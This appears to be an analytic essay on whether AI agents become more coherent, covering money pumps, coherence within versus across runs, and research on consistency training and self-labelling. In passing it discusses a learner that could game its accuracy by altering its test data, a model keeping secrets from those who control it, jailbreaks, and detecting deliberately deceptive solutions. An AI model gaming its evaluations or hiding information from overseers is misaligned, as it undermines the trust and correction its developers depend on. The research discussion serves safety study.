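Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, so its preferences imply that $2 and $1 are equally good. The conflict spreads to other goods. If the agent also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple at $2 each and two apples at $1 each. Much as someone who accepts one contradiction in logic can derive any conclusion, an agent that accepted everything its preferences implied would soon be indifferent between almost any two collections of goods, and so would have no more reason to become more coherent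 than to become less coherent.

Real agents don't seem to follow their preferences that far. People with inconsistent prices still prefer $2 to $1, and the student whom Lichtenstein talked through a money pump saw the problem quickly. They have a reason to reform because they compare the start of a series of trades with its end. An agent that only compared each step with the next would have no such reason. The apple example is therefore a weak objection to the claim that people and AIs will tend to reform, but a good objection to the claim that incoherence alone gives them a reason to do so.

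### Finding the conflicts

Searching for conflicts takes time. To learn all its preferences among 1,000 options, an agent has to make 499,500 pairwise comparisons. Checking them for consistency is then easy. If the agent is never indifferent, its choices fit a single ranking exactly when no two options win the same number of comparisons. (In the cycle of A, B and C, each wins once.) But if the choices also depend on ten yes-or-no facts about the situation, the number of comparisons rises to about 511 million. At a thousand comparisons a second, these would take about six days, and every further fact doubles the time. The agent may save time by waiting until a conflict is about to matter, provided that it recognises the situation in time.

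The agent also has to look for inconsistencies before it can repair them. Omohundro's argument assumes a system that already reasons about its own design, and training may not produce one. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a forum post by a machine learning researcher, points out that a program that learns from labelled examples could sometimes raise its accuracy by changing the data it will be tested on. An agent that wanted accuracy would do this, but in the researcher's experience ordinary learning programs don't, even when they have the opportunity. The way they are built may prevent them from finding the strategy. A program could likewise become very good at its task without examining its own preferences.

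Training might reward self-checking indirectly, because catching one's own contradictions helps with long proofs and plans. To repair its preferences, the agent would then have to carry this habit over from its work to what it wants. People who learned how money pumps work did something similar, becoming more consistent about other bets. Self-repair therefore still depends on whether training's effects spread to new cases. But a general skill of checking for contradictions is more likely to spread than the correction of any one preference, because the same check works on many subjects.

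### Coherent runs and coherent minds

Some people doubt that making an AI more capable will make it more coherent, partly because humans pursue the two so differently. Someone who wants more influence tries to earn money, befriend powerful people and study useful subjects. Someone who wants to resolve inner conflicts might take a long holiday to think about what they have really wanted, or try very different activities to see which they like. Gaining influence depends mostly on knowledge of the world, while inner harmony depends mostly on self-knowledge. A mind with limited capacity has to divide its effort between them, and some people who seek inner harmony all their lives accomplish little else. The sceptics add that children and language models both absorb a huge number of habits from other people long before they can reflect on them, and by then the habits are tangled together and hard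 to inspect.

One reply is that coherence requires much less than inner harmony. A coherent agent can want money, friends and leisure, as long as it doesn't act in ways that get it less of all three. A mind full of conflicting habits can also be highly consistent for a while, as when someone plays chess or spends twenty minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers. People also find ways to settle their conflicts, such as leaving their phone outside the bedroom when they know they would waste the night on it.

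These examples rebut the claim that a tangled mind can't produce coherent behaviour. They don't explain why training would let the coherent part control the rest, and an environment that rewards short-term habits may strengthen those habits instead.

A better reply is that long tasks require consistency only within a run, meaning one continuous stretch of work on a task, and not across all of a trained model's runs. If a model ranks its options differently in each run, much as Chawla and colleagues suggest, every run can be perfectly coherent while the choices across all its runs form a cycle. Training that scores each run separately never penalises this cycle.

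Sceptics can accept this reply and take some reassurance from it, because a model that is coherent only within runs need not have a lasting goal that all its runs pursue. That reassurance weakens if the runs share a memory or work on the same project, because one run can then undo another's work and hurt the agent's performance. AI companies want agents that keep learning and can work for weeks, which would expose more of these conflicts to penalties.

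Even then, the agent would become coherent only in the ways its work required. A useful agent must keep to its task when strangers try to dissuade it, but it can do that without being able to keep a secret from someone who controls everything it sees. A model that has learned to deny knowing a fact may still reveal it when someone asks in an unusual way.

### Training a model to agree with itself

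Developers can also build the search for conflicts into training. Ordinary training needs someone to supply the right answer, but developers can detect that two answers contradict each other without knowing which is right, so they can penalise disagreement in far more cases than people could label.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this for distractions that shouldn't affect a model's answer, such as a user's remark that they like a particular (wrong) option. They recorded the model's answer to each plain question, and then trained it to give the same answer when the distraction was present. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the quantity that this training reduces as

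*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *π*(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the answer to the plain question, the sum runs over the altered versions *x*, and *π* is the probability that a model with weights *θ* gives *y* in response to *x*. An altered question on which the model gives its plain answer half the time adds 0.69 to the total, and one on which it does so 90% of the time adds 0.11.

Irpan and colleagues tested Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that weren't used in training. The models adopted users' wrong suggestions less often, and their accuracy on plain questions didn't fall. The correction therefore extended to new questions, though the kind of distraction was the same. A second method trained the model's internal activity, rather than its answers, to match. It worked equally well against wrong suggestions but less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply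 with harmful requests.

The cyclic agent had no neutral standpoint from which to choose a repair. Here the developer provides one by using the model's answer to the plain question as the standard. This is reasonable when the added text is irrelevant, but if the model gets the plain question wrong, the training teaches it to repeat the mistake in the altered versions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method strengthens good behaviour a model already has but doesn't teach it new good behaviour. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

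### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and had models label their own training examples. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score

*U* = *αP* − *I*.

*I* counts logical contradictions among the labels, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct. *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, by summing the logarithms of the probabilities it gives those labels. *α* sets how much *P* counts relative to *I*.

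Suppose a model must label four statements true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires exactly one true label in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The choice among them depends on the model's existing idea of harmlessness, under which the labels best predict each other when honesty and correct code are both labelled more harmless.

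The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on labels from an external source.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
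|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's rating of each pair) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People got only 60% on the last task. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

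These results are impressive for training without outside answers. They fit the view that broad training had already given the models general concepts of truth and helpfulness, which the models applied unevenly.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

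log₂ *P*(*a*₁) + log₂ *P*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ *P*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

A highly coherent set of answers takes few bits to describe, so maximising coherence favours answers that follow a simple common pattern. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best complexity penalty of this kind comes from the model that most closely approximates the source of the data. Their proof concerns worst cases and needs a strong assumption that they acknowledge may not hold.

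Their own example shows that the most coherent answers can be less accurate on average. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and the rest never use it. Half of the rest put mustard on burgers and, independently, half put ketchup on chips; the others use other sauces. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a score of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Someone guessing a stranger's habits would get both answers right 30% of the time with mayonnaise, and 17.5% of the time with mustard and ketchup. But mustard and ketchup are each right 35% of the time, so that pair gets 0.7 answers right on average, while mayonnaise gets 0.6. Choosing the most coherent set therefore gives the best chance of getting every answer right, but can lower the average number of right answers.

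Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on a Llama model with a billion parameters. The model answered 100 maths questions and then, over 40 rounds, answered them again while shown some of its other answers. Averaged over 100 repetitions, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in the best round of each repetition averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. The model was also scored on the same questions it had been revising, so the results don't establish that it would do better on others.

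### Agreement on a wrong answer

Consistency can make a model's errors permanent. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of seven questions and 20% of the time on each of three others, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its average accuracy rises from 62% to 70%, but it now gets the three hard questions wrong every time. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the training has removed the variance and left the bias. Before training, a user could have seen the model's answers to those questions vary and known to be careful with them.

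Several of the experiments ran into versions of this problem. A model can predict its own labels very easily if they are all the same. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions from their search, it nearly always ended with identical labels on the task of choosing the better reply. Qiu and colleagues found that when the model revised its answers using only the latest ones, it sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of answers. They suspect that these answers fitted together well but were often wrong. To prevent this, they had the model generate half of its new answers without using the latest ones.

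Qiu and colleagues have some evidence that falsehoods are harder to keep consistent than truths. They asked GPT-5 to write both honest solutions and convincing wrong ones to difficult maths problems. A far smaller model rated the wrong solutions as more probable than the honest ones when it judged them singly, but as fitting less well with solutions to related problems. This is a promising way to catch deliberate deception, at least of the kind GPT-5 produced on request. It protects less against an honest mistake that a model makes in the same way every time, since those answers may fit together very well.

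Agreement also can't supply an idea the model doesn't have. Wen and colleagues made up a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only to label which of two poems was better. Its labels matched the judge's choices no more often than chance, because its own idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.
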